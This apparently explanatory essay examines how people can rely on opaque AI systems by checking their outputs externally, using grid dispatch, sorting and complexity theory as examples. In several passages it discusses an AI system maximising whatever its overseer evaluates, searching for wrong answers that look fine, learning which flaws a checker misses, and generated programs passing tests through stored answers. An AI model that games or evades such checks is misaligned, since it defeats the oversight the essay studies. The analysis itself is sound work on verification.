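# Relying on an AI system you cannot fully specify or understand by checking it with external tools

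## The problem and the terms needed to discuss it

External verification of an AI system means checking its outputs and behaviour with tools outside the system, such as test programs, proof checkers, monitors and human reviewers, to decide whether to rely on it. It matters most when the usual reasons for trust are missing. A bank trusts its accounting software partly because the programmers wrote down what the software should do and can read how it does it. Neither is true of neural networks, the technology behind most current AI. Engineers train a network on examples instead of writing its rules, and although they can print out every number inside it, they cannot interpret those numbers well enough to predict what the network will do with a new input. An *opaque system* is one like this, whose inputs and outputs are visible but whose workings cannot be interpreted.

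The operator of an electricity grid might request a program that decides, for each interval of the coming day, which power stations run and how much each one produces. *GO Competition Challenge 3* (Holzer, Elbert and colleagues, 2024) sets out this task in full for a contest funded by the US Department of Energy. Its conditions cover the balance of production and consumption, how fast each station can change its output, reserves of spare capacity, voltage limits, and the unplanned loss of a line. Finding the best plan is NP-hard, meaning no known method is quick on every large instance, so an operator might well want a fast neural solver to draw up tomorrow's schedule. IBM Research has built one, called GENCO, for grids of up to 10,000 buses (the nodes of the network).

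### Three handicaps

The operator then cannot state everything she wants from a schedule, understand the schedule she gets, or understand the system that produced it. Each of these three problems can occur without the others, though people often group them under the phrase "black box".

A person can understand a system fully and still be unable to specify everything they want from it. Suppose a wedding host writes a twenty-line script to produce the seating plan. She can read the script and follow the plan at a glance, but she cannot list in advance every pair of guests who would spoil the evening for each other.

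Engineers can write a conventional dispatch program around a published algorithm, with the cost and every constraint spelled out, and still get a solution that nobody can follow. With 1,000 generators and 48 intervals, a size that Holzer and colleagues call fairly difficult but reasonable, the solution contains 48,000 on-or-off decisions, and no reader can hold in mind why, for example, generator 612 shuts down in interval 31.

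People can rely on some answers from an AI system without understanding how it works. If someone asks a neural network for two factors of 8,051 and gets 83 and 97, the request was exact, and simple multiplication confirms the answer.

The handicaps also occur in pairs. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks a language model (a neural network trained on text) for code that removes duplicates from a list. A typical answer is a single line that turns [1,2,3,2,4] into [1,2,3,4]. Any programmer can follow the line, but a user who wanted to remove every number that appears more than once, and didn't say so, expected [1,3,4].

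The three handicaps need to be distinguished because their remedies differ. Even a perfect account of the network's workings would not remind the operator of a requirement she forgot. External checks can largely compensate for the other two handicaps. If a trustworthy test shows that the schedule keeps every generator within its limits, the operator can manage without knowing the reasons for the schedule or how the solver works, but she still has to state what to test. In *Safeguarded AI*, a British government research agency's programme thesis that lists grid dispatch among its possible applications, Ammann likewise expects trust to concentrate in the specifications and the assumptions around them as machines take over the search for proofs.

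### The terms, on a grid of three stations

A toy power grid with three stations is enough to define the terms. It must supply 600 megawatts (MW) for one hour. A solver proposes the plan in the last column.

| Station | Minimum when running (MW) | Maximum (MW) | Cost per MWh | Plan (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 100 | 500 | £40 | 400 |
| East | 100 | 400 | £50 | 100 |
| South | 100 | 300 | £70 | 100 |

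A *property* is something true or false of an output, a program or a system's behaviour. For example, "The three outputs add up to 600 MW" is a property of the plan. A *specification* is a written statement of the properties wanted. The specification for this plan has three: the outputs add up to 600 MW, each running station stays between its minimum and maximum, and if any one station fails, the stations still running can supply all 600 MW. This specification is *formal*, because a machine can check it, and *partial*, because it leaves out much that the operator cares about, including voltage.

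A *verifier* is any person, program or procedure that decides whether to accept a claim or an output. The *prover* is the untrusted party that supplies it, here the solver. For this specification, the verifier can be ten lines of code. They add 400, 100 and 100, compare each figure with its limits, then remove each station in turn to check that the others can still meet demand. The others can reach 700 MW without North, 800 without East and 900 without South, so the plan passes. A plan with North at 500, East at 100 and South switched off would cost £25,000 instead of £28,000, but the verifier rejects it because if North fails, East can reach only 400 MW, leaving 200 MW of demand unserved.

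Suppose the solver also claims that no acceptable plan costs less than £28,000. A real grid has too many possible plans to try them all, so the solver can instead supply a *certificate*, an object that accompanies an output and makes a property of it easy to check. Here the certificate is a short argument. If only two stations were running and one failed, the remaining station could not supply 600 MW, so all three must run, each at 100 MW or more. If every megawatt-hour cost £40, the bill would be £24,000. But at least 100 megawatt-hours come from East, at £10 extra per megawatt-hour, and at least 100 come from South, at £30 extra, which adds at least £4,000. The verifier can check this argument without knowing how the solver found its plan. For harder mathematical claims, the certificate can be a formal proof and the verifier a *proof checker*, a program that tests mechanically whether each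 step follows from the rules.

A verifier is *sound* if it does not accept what is false, and its *soundness error* is the chance that it does. Suppose a verifier checks a day's schedule by inspecting 12 of its 48 half-hours at random. If only one half-hour is bad, the verifier accepts the schedule 36 times in 48, a soundness error of 75%. A verifier that inspects all 48 has, in theory, a soundness error of zero.

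*Completeness* is the opposite virtue: a complete verifier accepts what is true once it has proper evidence. Soundness alone is cheap, since a verifier that rejects everything has it. Leroy, in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, makes the same point about compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions. A compiler that returns an error on every input satisfies his definition of a verified compiler and is useless. Some incompleteness is unavoidable, too. No procedure can decide for every pair of programs whether one is a faithful translation of the other, so a sound verifier of translations has to turn down some good ones. (Lahiri applies the two words to specifications, where their sense flips: he calls a specification sound if it does not reject valid programs, and complete if it rejects the wrong ones.)

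The last term is the *trusted base*, which is everything that must be right for a verified claim to hold. On the toy grid, that includes the ten lines of code, the compiler and processor that run them, the forecast of 600 MW, the figures in the table, and the assumption that stations fail one at a time. If a fouled boiler limits East to 250 MW, the failure of North leaves 550 MW to meet a demand of 600 MW, even though the verifier's arithmetic is correct. Proofs also have a trusted base. Leroy's compiler, CompCert, comes with a machine-checked proof that its output behaves as the source program prescribes, but when he described it, the proof did not cover the parser, assembler, or linker.

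### Three things one can verify

A check can concern a single output, the system that produces outputs, or behaviour during operation. Success means something different in each case.

Verifying a single output, such as Tuesday's schedule, gives the operator grounds to believe that it meets the specification, but no grounds for any belief about Wednesday's schedule. The result for Tuesday's schedule holds whether a careful engineer, a neural network or a random process produced it.

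Verifying the system that produces the answers is more ambitious, because a successful proof covers every input within its scope, including inputs nobody has tried. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) reports such proofs for small trained blocks that work with three language models and answer questions about people in a set of statements. For all 23 training runs that learned the task, the proofs establish that the block answers correctly at every size, under stated conditions. A block from a run that had not learned the task answered all 3,000 random cases correctly when the researchers let it run until it settled. But at the step where the model reads its answer, the block was wrong on chains of four or more statements, and the proof procedure rejected it. The proofs take the block's input bits as given, so how accurately the surrounding model supplies those bits must still be measured.

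Testing gives weaker support for the same sort of belief. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, and infers that its failure rate is probably below one per million miles under the same conditions. "Probably" overstates the evidence, because a car that fails once per million miles on average still has a 37% chance of completing its first million without a failure. The conditions may also change. The paper notes that human drivers may become more aggressive around such cars once they are used to them.

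Verifying a system's outputs can be nearly as good as verifying the system itself. Leroy shows that an unverified compiler becomes, in effect, a verified one if a checker that has been proven correct examines each translation and the combined program returns an error whenever the check fails. This works without anyone having to understand the compiler. The "self-proving models" of Amit and colleagues are a counterpart for neural networks. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) describes them as demonstrating the correctness of their outputs to a fixed verifier.

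When a checker rejects a plan for running a power grid, the operator may be left without one. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the coding agent of the same name helped a neural network find feasible solutions to a power-flow problem, meaning solutions that meet all the constraints, in over 88% of cases, up from 14%. A sound checker would block every infeasible plan from that network, but would leave the operator with no plan in up to 12% of cases. This is more serious than a compiler rejecting a file, which delays a programmer by an afternoon, because a grid operator with no schedule at six in the evening has an emergency. She therefore needs a fallback that someone has also verified.

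Behaviour during operation still has to be checked, because the schedule that passed on Monday night was based on that night's forecast. A monitor that compares live readings with the limits can show whether the system has stayed within them so far. If the monitor can also hand control to a simpler backup, the operator can reasonably expect the system to keep within the limits, provided that the sensors, the switchover and the backup all work. A monitor that cannot hand over control can only report errors, and Lahiri notes that run-time checks in software detect an error only when something triggers it.

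### The steering problem

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave an early and unusually exact statement of the wider question in Arbital's *The steering problem*, written before the 2016 US election. He asks whether programmers who can use human-level cognitive abilities as black boxes can write a program as useful as a well-motivated person with the same abilities.

Christiano makes this precise with an imaginary person called Hugh. Each black box comes with a contract. For example, one box takes a statement and returns a probability, and it counts as Hugh-level if its judgments are never predictably worse than Hugh's. A program is as useful as Hugh for a task if any project that would employ Hugh, or affordable copies of him, for that task can be efficiently converted to use the program instead, without much more time, computation, human labour or side effects. The main attraction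 of this definition is that it doesn't have to list what makes work useful. "Well-motivated" means that Hugh wants the user's project to succeed.

Christiano's example is an AI system that runs an academic conference. The organisers could try to write down everything that makes a conference good, but they would never finish. They could have the system imitate successful organisers, but it would at best match what those organisers already achieve. Or they could have it maximise the satisfaction that attendees report, but a superficial survey would lead to a superficially good conference, and a thorough one would add greatly to the cost. Christiano finds it unclear how to solve the problem even with a box that runs any algorithm in a single step.

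Arbital gives three reasons why people can keep decisions for themselves only while AI systems remain limited. A million people cannot oversee a billion machines, some decisions come too fast for a human to take part, and an overseer may understand the work as poorly as a physics undergraduate in charge of a team of world-class physicists. Under delegation, a person (the principal) rewards the AI system (the agent) for approved work. The agent then has reason to do good work only where the principal can verify its quality, and it will maximise whatever the principal evaluates. Christiano concedes in a follow-up, *The state of the steering problem*, that an AI steered as a black box might "know" that its users are making a mistake and not care. The alternative is to work from inside the box, but he could not see how to make that succeed even in principle.

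External verification is meant to do less than solve the steering problem. It is a form of delegation in which we try to expand what the principal can verify. A checker tests only the properties on its list, so it would miss a voltage problem if the operator forgot to list voltage, whereas a well-motivated engineer who noticed the omission would tell her.

### Meeting a specification and having the right one

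A machine can often determine whether a plan meets its specification, because both are written down. Whether the specification is the right one depends on what people want and how the world works. Lahiri holds that the user is the only oracle for this second question, where an *oracle* is a source of answers that one can query but not reason about formally.

Experts can approve a specification that fails to capture what was intended. Lahiri describes a formal specification for a program that finds the elements common to two lists. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists, and no element to appear twice. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but an empty list always satisfies it. A specification for the grid can fail in the same way. If it requires only that production equal consumption, and the solver may adjust consumption, then a plan that cuts off every customer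 satisfies it, because both are zero. Holzer and colleagues, whose model lets some consumers' demand be adjusted, guard against this by including the value of the electricity served in the quantity to be maximised.

Other omissions occur because the specification's language cannot express the requirement. The simplified "DC" model that planners normally use for dispatch assumes constant voltage magnitudes, so it cannot include a voltage limit. A plan may satisfy every constraint in that model and still push voltages outside engineering limits once the stations carry it out. Real-time controls normally correct this, but Holzer and colleagues warn that when the controls reach the end of their range, equipment can be damaged and failures can cascade.

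Voltage problems contributed to the blackout in continental Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025. In a final report published by ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, an expert panel identified gaps in voltage and reactive power control among many interacting causes. The panel called it the first blackout of its kind, and ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring* (2026) explains that this means the first caused by overvoltage. The blackout shows how serious the consequences can be when a grid fails to meet a requirement that the usual planning model cannot express, though these findings are not evidence that a dispatch program was at fault.

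Relying on an opaque system therefore starts before any checking. People first have to choose requests whose answers someone can check and write a partial specification worth meeting. A checker can then guide the search for answers or the training of the system, and the prover can supply proofs when the claims are mathematical. Where nothing formal exists, people have to question the system and judge its replies. The next step is to prove properties of the network itself, and the harder step after that is to connect any proof to physical equipment and enforce limits while the equipment runs. Until this is done, no one can judge whether the evidence is enough for a use in which failure kills people, or how far external verification can support that judgment.

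## Choosing requests whose answers can be checked

Someone who has to rely on an opaque system can still choose what to ask it for, and some answers take far less work to check than to produce. Factoring is the standard example. Multiplying 83 by 97 confirms that they are factors of 8,051, but finding them by trying each prime in turn takes 23 divisions, because 83 is the 23rd prime.

The gap between the work of factoring a number and the work of checking the factors widens quickly as the numbers grow. In September 2026 Eric Lu, of the AI company Cognition, factored RSA-260, a 260-digit number from an old public challenge. Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* (2026) puts the work at about 4,900 days of computing on a single graphics chip, worth roughly $414,000. Lu's software, which AI coding agents helped him write and tune, gathered 13.85 billion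 intermediate results. Anyone can check the factors by multiplying them together, without examining the software or those results. Long multiplication of the two factors takes some 17,000 single-digit multiplications, which a laptop finishes in a fraction of a second.

### The class NP

Computer scientists use the class NP to describe problems whose "yes" answers can be checked quickly. A problem in NP is a family of yes-or-no questions, such as "Does 8,051 have a factor between 2 and 90?" and the same question about other numbers. The answer to this one is yes, and the factor 83 is a *witness*, or certificate, that proves it. A problem belongs to NP if every "yes" has a witness that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Lecture notes from the University at Buffalo put a similar limit on the length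 of the witness. As the newsletter Computer Things points out, NP has no such requirement for a "no", so a problem can be in NP even if nobody has a quick way to confirm that no solution exists.

NP includes every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time, a class called P, so a problem in NP is not necessarily hard to solve. Most computer scientists believe that some NP problems lie outside P, but nobody has proved it, and beliefs about hardness can change. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption that solving a basic NP problem called 3-SAT takes time that grows exponentially with the problem's size. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that OpenAI had verified the argument with the proof checker Lean, but that outside experts had not yet examined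 it.

Factoring might turn out to be easy too. In November 2026 rumours spread that an AI laboratory had broken RSA-2048, a form of encryption that relies on the difficulty of factoring a 617-digit number. According to Freedom Bunker's *Germany Investigates Whether RSA-2048 Has Been Cracked* (2026), no laboratory had publicly claimed it. Even a polynomial-time factoring method could be too slow to use. IlSoftware.it's *L'AI ha davvero violato RSA?* (2026) describes a hypothetical one that needs n¹⁰ steps for a number n bits long. At a billion billion steps a second, it would take about 41 million years to break RSA-2048.

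The difficulty of factoring matters little to someone who only wants to check factors. If factoring became easy, encryption that relies on that difficulty would suffer, but confirming a factorisation by multiplication would take no more computation than before. The person making the request needs an answer that is practical to check, whether or not it was hard to produce.

### Wentworth's objection

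John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), thinks people draw too much comfort from NP. His argument runs as follows:

1. People who say that checking is easier than producing usually have NP problems in mind.
2. NP contains, by definition, problems whose solutions are easy to check.
3. So the most that NP supports is that checking is easier than producing when checking is easy to begin with.
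4. For other problems the order can reverse.

His example of a reversal is the request for a program that halts, or eventually stops. Anyone can meet this request with one line that prints "hello". But Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it halts. For example, a program could go through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop when it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Deciding whether this program halts requires settling Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742.

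The reversal depends on the producer handing over only the program. The same can happen with factoring. Anyone can quickly make a 617-digit number with exactly two prime factors by multiplying two large primes. A stranger who receives only the product has no practical way to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors, but can check easily if the producer includes the primes. For a program that halts, Computer Things suggests using the number of steps it takes as the witness. The verifier runs the program for that many steps and sees whether it has stopped, which works if the number is small enough to wait for.

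Wentworth's later examples are harder to turn into requests whose answers can be checked. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he argues that most real-world problems are not in NP. A shopper who wants the refrigerator that best serves her long-term values cannot write a test for it. A proof would not help her either, because she couldn't tell whether it made the right assumptions about her values. If 100 workers each make one part of a product and it fails at launch, a worker may still not know whether his own part was sound. A reader of a biology paper can look for signs of bad statistics, but the paper may not contain enough information to show whether the result is correct.

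A faster computer would not solve any of these problems. The shopper has no specification, while the worker and the reader have a clear question but too little evidence. Wentworth is right that such cases are common. They are a reason to be selective about requests, but they don't show that checking fails when a request has a clear specification and a certificate.

### Rejecting what is hard to check

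Christiano's reply to the halting example was that nobody has to accept the first answer. If he asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and gets one of 6.000001 inches, he can ask for a taller pile instead of looking for a better ruler. If he asks for a program that halts and gets one that searches for a contradiction in arithmetic, he can ask for another. Plenty of halting programs are easy to check, so he loses nothing by insisting on one.

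Wentworth answered that this deals only with answers that look doubtful, whereas a system working against its user would search for wrong answers that look fine. Christiano expected that someone else, including another AI system, could point out the trick, and that people can usually confirm a flaw once they know where it is. For example, a researcher who claims to have found a security hole can prove it by breaking in. Christiano asked for an example of software with a hole whose existence is hard to confirm. Wentworth thought people would mostly fail to notice such examples even if they were common, so the lack of known examples proves little. Christiano suggested looking for flaws that take one hour, ten hours or a hundred hours to notice, in fields where people eventually learn the truth. He had looked at some entries from a contest for innocent-looking malicious code, and found that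 laypeople could recognise the attack fairly quickly once someone explained it.

Christiano seems right about confirming flaws, but the person relying on the program needs to know that no flaws remain. Suppose 10 programs in 100 have a flaw and a flaw-finder catches 9 of the 10. The user accepts the other 91 programs, of which one, or about 1.1%, is flawed. If the system writing the programs has learned which flaws the finder misses, the 90% catch rate no longer applies, and all 10 flawed programs may get through.

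Asking again also gives the reviewer another chance to accept a bad answer. If she wrongly accepts one bad answer in 100, and the system produces only bad answers, she has a 63% chance of accepting at least one in 100 independent attempts. A long run of rejections is a sign that something is wrong with the request or the system, and she should stop and find out what.

For some problems, every useful answer may be hard to check. In September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI-written solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that mathematicians believe the 166-page proof is technically correct but have found it very difficult to read. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University thinks it could help the field after serious rewriting. Mathematicians could ask for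 a clearer proof, but there may be no short one. In that case, a version that a machine can check would be more useful than another rejection.

A new drug doesn't offer even that option, because no document can replace giving the drug to patients. Someone who rejected every candidate that lacked a quick check would approve no drugs, whether harmful or useful. Christiano's rule works when at least some of the useful answers are easy to check. If none are, it protects people only by leaving them without an answer, and they have to decide whether a slower check is worthwhile.

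### Rice's theorem

The halting problem is one case of a more general limit, proved by Henry Rice, on deciding *semantic* properties of programs. These depend only on what a program computes, so two programs that halt on the same inputs and give the same outputs must either both have a semantic property or both lack it. "Never outputs a number above 400" is semantic, whereas "is shorter than 100 lines" is not. Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato (2018), in *Program Analysis Is Harder Than Verification*, give the theorem for programs in any Turing-complete language, one that can express every computation. An algorithm can decide for every program whether it has a given semantic property if and only if all programs have the property or none do.

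No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it ever outputs a number above the limit of 400. Suppose one could. Take any program P and any input, and write a new program that runs P on that input, hiding any output from P, and then outputs 500. If P halts, the new program exceeds the limit. If P never halts, the new program outputs nothing and so stays within it. We could then use the algorithm to decide whether P halts on that input, but Turing proved that no algorithm can do this for every program and input.

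The theorem does not rule out reliable verifiers. Cousot and colleagues consider verifiers that answer either "true" or "don't know". Such a verifier can be sound, but for any nontrivial semantic property, a sound verifier must answer "don't know" about some programs that have the property.

It also does not prevent anyone from proving a property of one particular program. Suppose a dispatch program for East, the station with a 400 MW limit, ends with an instruction to output 400 whenever the calculated figure is higher. Even if the calculation comes from a neural network that nobody understands, the program never outputs more than 400, and the proof depends only on that last line. This does not prove that the three stations together still supply 600 MW. People can ask for programs structured to make such proofs easy and reject the rest, though they will sometimes reject a good program as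 a result.

Cousot and colleagues also make the asymmetry between checking and producing precise for programs. An *analyser* finds a true statement about a program, while a *verifier* only checks a statement that someone supplies. An analyser can always serve as a verifier. For example, if it finds that a program's output stays between 0 and 380, a simple comparison shows that the output never exceeds 400. When there are infinitely many possible statements, a verifier cannot in general be turned into an analyser, so finding is strictly harder than checking in that setting.

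### Safety, trust and general intelligence

In a related argument, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) prove in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* that no AI system can be safe, trusted and generally intelligent at once. The result depends heavily on their definitions, under which an AI system either solves a task or abstains. A system is *safe* if it never makes a false claim, and *trust* is the assumption that it is safe. It is an *AGI*, an artificial general intelligence, if it has a non-zero chance of solving each task instance for which a human has a provably correct solution.

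The simplest version of the proof assumes a system, A, that always answers and always gives the same answer to the same question. One can write a program that asks A whether the program itself halts, then runs forever if A says yes and halts at once if A answers anything else. A "yes" would be false, so a safe A never gives it, and the program halts. A person who trusts A can follow this reasoning and prove that the program halts, but A cannot give that answer. Training a new version of A to handle this program doesn't help, because one can write a similar program about the new version.

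Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to planning and to finding routes through a network. They also relax the definition of safety to require only that the system's stated probabilities lie within 0.25 of the true ones. Even under this definition, for any safe system that always finishes its calculation, there is a program that provably halts with probability at least 0.99 but on which the system always abstains.

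The definition of AGI is the demanding part. A system that outperforms people on every other task still fails to meet it if it misses one contrived program, and Panigrahy and Sharan accept that such a system could solve a vast number of interesting problems. The result also depends on which answers are permitted. If A could reply "this program halts if A is safe", the program would stop and the reply would be true. The same trick works on people. If a program asks Alice whether it will halt, and runs forever if she says yes, she cannot answer correctly, although her neighbour can see the answer.

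The result is less worrying than it sounds for someone who relies on external checks. They check each of the opaque system's claims before using it, so they don't need the system to be right every time. They do have to assume that their proof checker never makes a false claim, but a proof checker doesn't need to be generally intelligent.

### Yudkowsky's claim about decisive outputs

Contrived programs are easy to avoid, but the outputs that matter most may also be impossible to check. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who expects advanced AI to kill everyone unless much changes, argued this in 2022 about "pivotal" acts. He uses the term for acts powerful enough to prevent anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. In his view, no output exists that would be safe to use for this once humans had checked it, but unsafe without the check.

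If people already knew how to carry out such an act, he argues, they could do it without the AI. So the AI must know something they don't, at least that a certain sequence of actions leads to the result they want. People therefore can't use their own knowledge to work out everything the sequence will do. An AI whose plans they could fully trace in advance would be much weaker than humans in that domain.

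Yudkowsky also gives the example of showing an air conditioner's design to people in the thirteenth century, who would not understand why the air comes out cold. They could still build one and feel whether the air is cold. This check requires no theory, but people must be able to survive a failed attempt, and Yudkowsky thinks they might not survive a failed first attempt at a pivotal act.

Christiano called the claim probably wrong and clearly overconfident. In his experience of research and development, checking is much easier than producing in virtually every domain. People who could never design a graphics chip can run programs on one and see whether it works, and physicists can test a theory that they could not have invented. Wentworth disagreed, arguing that most of the difficulty in an expert's work lies in knowing what to ask and what to pay attention to, which a non-expert checker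 doesn't know. Even experts miss errors, as when mathematicians generally accepted Alfred Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem for eleven years before someone refuted it. Christiano granted that a determined designer could produce a chip that looks useful and isn't, but he thought this would be harder than making a useful one. He thought recognising an argument that exposes the fake would be easier than either.

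Whether people can check a decisive output from an AI depends on the form it takes. On 23 November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published separate proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the claim that P and NP differ. The result does not settle whether P and NP differ. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that Anthropic's proof had passed three independently written proof checkers, though no full review by human mathematicians was on public record. People can check such a proof without following it because they only need to know whether one stated theorem is true. They can't check a plan for changing the world this way, because they would have to judge it by all its effects, which nobody can list.

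Yudkowsky's argument is therefore strong against plans of action but much weaker against proofs and programs. He could reply that no proof or program would be decisive, and nobody has shown otherwise. Others reject the premise that safety depends on a single decisive act. If AI develops gradually, many modest contributions that people can check might be enough.

### Sorting requests into four groups

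One request often asks for several things, so the first step is to split it into separate properties. For each property, the person making the request then goes through these questions and stops at the first yes:

1. Can a program test the answer directly in the time available?
2. Can the system supply a certificate that makes the test cheap?
3. Would a trial in the world settle it, at an acceptable risk and before the decision is due?

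If every answer is no, the property is not checkable in time.

| Request | Property wanted | Check | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor a 260-digit number | The factors multiply to give the number | One multiplication | Checkable by machine |
| Write a dispatch program for East | It never outputs more than 400 MW | A proof checker tests the proof supplied with the program | Checkable with a certificate |
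| Propose a new drug | It helps patients and does not harm them | Clinical trials | Checkable only by trial in the world |
| Draw up a 30-year economic plan | The country is better off after 30 years | Wait 30 years | Not checkable in time |

The dispatch program needs a certificate because nobody can test it on every input. If it takes three 32-bit numbers, there are about 8 × 10²⁸ combinations, and a computer that tried a billion a second would need about 2.5 trillion years. Instead of reading a fixed certificate, a verifier can also question the prover in an interactive proof, which makes it possible to check some claims that have no short certificate.

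A drug trial gives weaker support than a proof. If a drug causes a serious reaction in one patient in 1,000, there is a 74% chance that nobody in a trial of 300 patients will have that reaction, and larger trials cost more. An economic plan is even harder to check, because there is no identical country without the plan to compare against, and the results come long after the decision.

People can often make part of a request easier to check. A computer can check whether the plan's budget adds up. The government can ask for forecasts for next year and compare them with what happens, or try one reversible measure in a single region. These checks don't confirm that the whole plan is good, so the government should not hand the 30-year decision to the system based on them.

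The most tempting mistake when sorting requests is to check an easier property instead of the one wanted. For example, someone who wants a drug that helps patients recover might test only whether a simulated molecule binds to its target. One sign of this mistake is that answers keep passing the check but disappoint the people who use them. A trial can also end before a slow harm appears, or show that something failed without showing which part. Wentworth's 100 workers have this last problem, which their employer could reduce by testing each part separately before the launch.

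## Writing a specification when the goal cannot be fully stated

People can seldom write down everything they want from a system, so they usually settle for a partial specification. Sorting a list is a good test of how much a partial specification achieves, because everyone knows what a sorted list looks like.

### Sorting a list

Suppose someone wants a program that sorts numbers but specifies only that no number in the output may come directly before a smaller one. A program that ignores its input and always returns [2, 4, 6] satisfies this specification, as does one that always returns an empty list, which has no numbers to be out of order.

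The natural fix is to add "and contains the same items as the input". But if this means only that the two lists have the same values, a program that turns [3, 1, 3] into [1, 3] still meets the specification, even though it loses a 3. The specification must require each value to appear the same number of times in both lists. The table compares the three versions on the input [3, 1, 3], which should become [1, 3, 3].

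| Output | In order | In order, same values | In order, same values equally often |
|---|---|---|---|
| [ ] | accepted | rejected | rejected |
| [2, 4, 6] | accepted | rejected | rejected |
| [1, 3] | accepted | accepted | rejected |
| [3, 3, 1] | rejected | rejected | rejected |
| [1, 3, 3] | accepted | accepted | accepted |

For any list of numbers, the last version allows exactly one output. A verifier can check it by comparing neighbours and counting values.

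The specification still does not limit running time. A program could try every ordering of the list until it found one that was in order. Twenty numbers have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orderings, so at a billion orderings a second this could take 77 years. If the specification requires only that every output be correct, it allows a program that runs forever without outputting anything. It also doesn't limit memory use or forbid a program that sorts the list correctly from sending a copy to a stranger.

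Programs like this turn up in practice. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AUXSPEC*, had language models write solutions to thousands of programming puzzles and tested them on small inputs. A language model then reviewed 3,667 programs that had passed every test and rejected 717. It judged 234 too slow for the input sizes the puzzles allowed. Another 270 relied on a step counter that could hide a failure to finish, and 15 returned stored answers to the test cases. Proofs later showed that nine of the step-counter rejections were false alarms, because the counter was always large enough.

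The user can add a time limit, such as "at most 10,000 comparisons to sort 1,000 numbers". Merge sort, a standard method, passes because it needs at most 8,977. A simpler method that inserts each number into its place in turn can need 499,500, so it fails. Each such requirement guarantees one more property, but not the ones left unstated. Leaving properties unstated matters more when a system searches hard for any program that passes, because it may find programs that no human programmer would think of writing.

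### Ways to specify less than everything

The simplest approach is to state only *necessary conditions*, which every acceptable answer must meet. For example, the output of a sorting program must be in order. A correct necessary condition never rejects a good answer, and people can add more conditions as they think of them, without first agreeing on a full description of the goal. But an answer that meets all the stated conditions may still be bad in some other way.

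Where a bad answer would be dangerous, a *sufficient condition* may be better. It guarantees safety but rejects some safe answers. For example, a factory can prevent a robot arm from hitting anyone by requiring that it move only when its cage is locked and empty, though this rules out many harmless movements. Dalrymple and colleagues mention a much broader condition of this kind, that an AI system should have no incentive to influence the outside world. They acknowledge that such conditions bring their own difficulties.

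Another approach is to forbid particular harms instead of describing a good result. Engineers often find it easier to name the worst accidents in their field than to define good work, and they routinely specify that a robot must not collide with anything or that a drone must stay within a region. These prohibitions don't rule out harms that were left off. A system that does nothing may also satisfy them all, just as the empty list satisfied the requirement "in order", so the specification should also require the system to do its job.

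Because doing nothing can also cause harm, a specification can limit harm relative to that baseline. Ammann gives the example of an upper bound on the probability of a harmful outcome compared with what would happen if the system did nothing. If the chance of a blackout is 4 in 1,000 without a new controller, the specification might allow at most 5 in 1,000 with it. A system can fully meet a fixed limit like this, but not a goal like "make blackouts as unlikely as possible". Dalrymple and colleagues want safety specifications to have this advantage, so that a system that has met one is under no pressure to keep optimising.

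When people are unsure which specification is right, they can use several, or give each a probability. Suppose engineers think the safe distance between a robot and a person is 1 metre with probability 20%, 2 metres with probability 50% and 3 metres with probability 30%. A robot that stays 2.5 metres away meets the right specification with probability 70%. If the engineers insist on 95%, it has to stay 3 metres away. However, the engineers need some basis for the probabilities, and this approach doesn't help if every candidate specification omits the same thing.

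Specifications can also be ranked by priority. For a self-driving car, Dalrymple and colleagues propose a ranked "rulebook", which could let the car cross a solid line to avoid a pedestrian. They also propose a smaller core specification that a backup system would maintain when the car meets conditions its designers did not plan for.

When a concept is too hard to define by hand, a specification can rely on a learned component to recognise it. A colour image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels contains about 3.1 million numbers, and nobody knows how to write a formula that picks out the images containing a person. But a neural network can learn to recognise people, and the specification can then require that the car never drive within a metre of anything the network labels a person. A proof that the car meets this requirement doesn't cover people the network fails to label. If the network misses one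 pedestrian in 10,000 and the car meets 100 a day, the car will fail to recognise someone about once every 100 days, even though the proof is correct.

Learning a whole specification from human choices is harder still. Dalrymple and colleagues note that even unlimited data from most sources would fit more than one account of what people want, and that people usually cannot interpret the account a system learns. Specifying the whole system instead of one component can help. For example, engineers cannot define correct object recognition, but they can require that a car never touch a pedestrian, as long as they have a model of where cars and pedestrians are.

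Finally, a specification can include a human judgement. A hospital might require a pharmacist to approve every prescription an AI system writes before it reaches a patient. A machine can check for the approval, while the pharmacist considers factors that nobody wrote into the specification. This takes time, and it guarantees that a pharmacist approved each prescription, which is weaker than guaranteeing that each prescription was right.

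### The ladder of specifications

Dalrymple and colleagues arrange specifications on a ladder with eight levels, according to how much safety each would provide if people implemented it successfully.

| Level | Specification |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | A pool of human judges evaluates the system's safety |
| 2 | A text in ordinary language, which a black-box AI system interprets |
| 3 | Hand-written formal statements of limited properties that are fairly easy to express |
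| 4 | A formal statement at the top, with neural components that link some human concepts to the physical world |
| 5 | Parts that an AI system writes and people audit in full, combined into a whole |
| 6 | Hand-written formal statements of comprehensive safety properties, which take great effort to express |
| 7 | A complete statement of everything people might want in every context |

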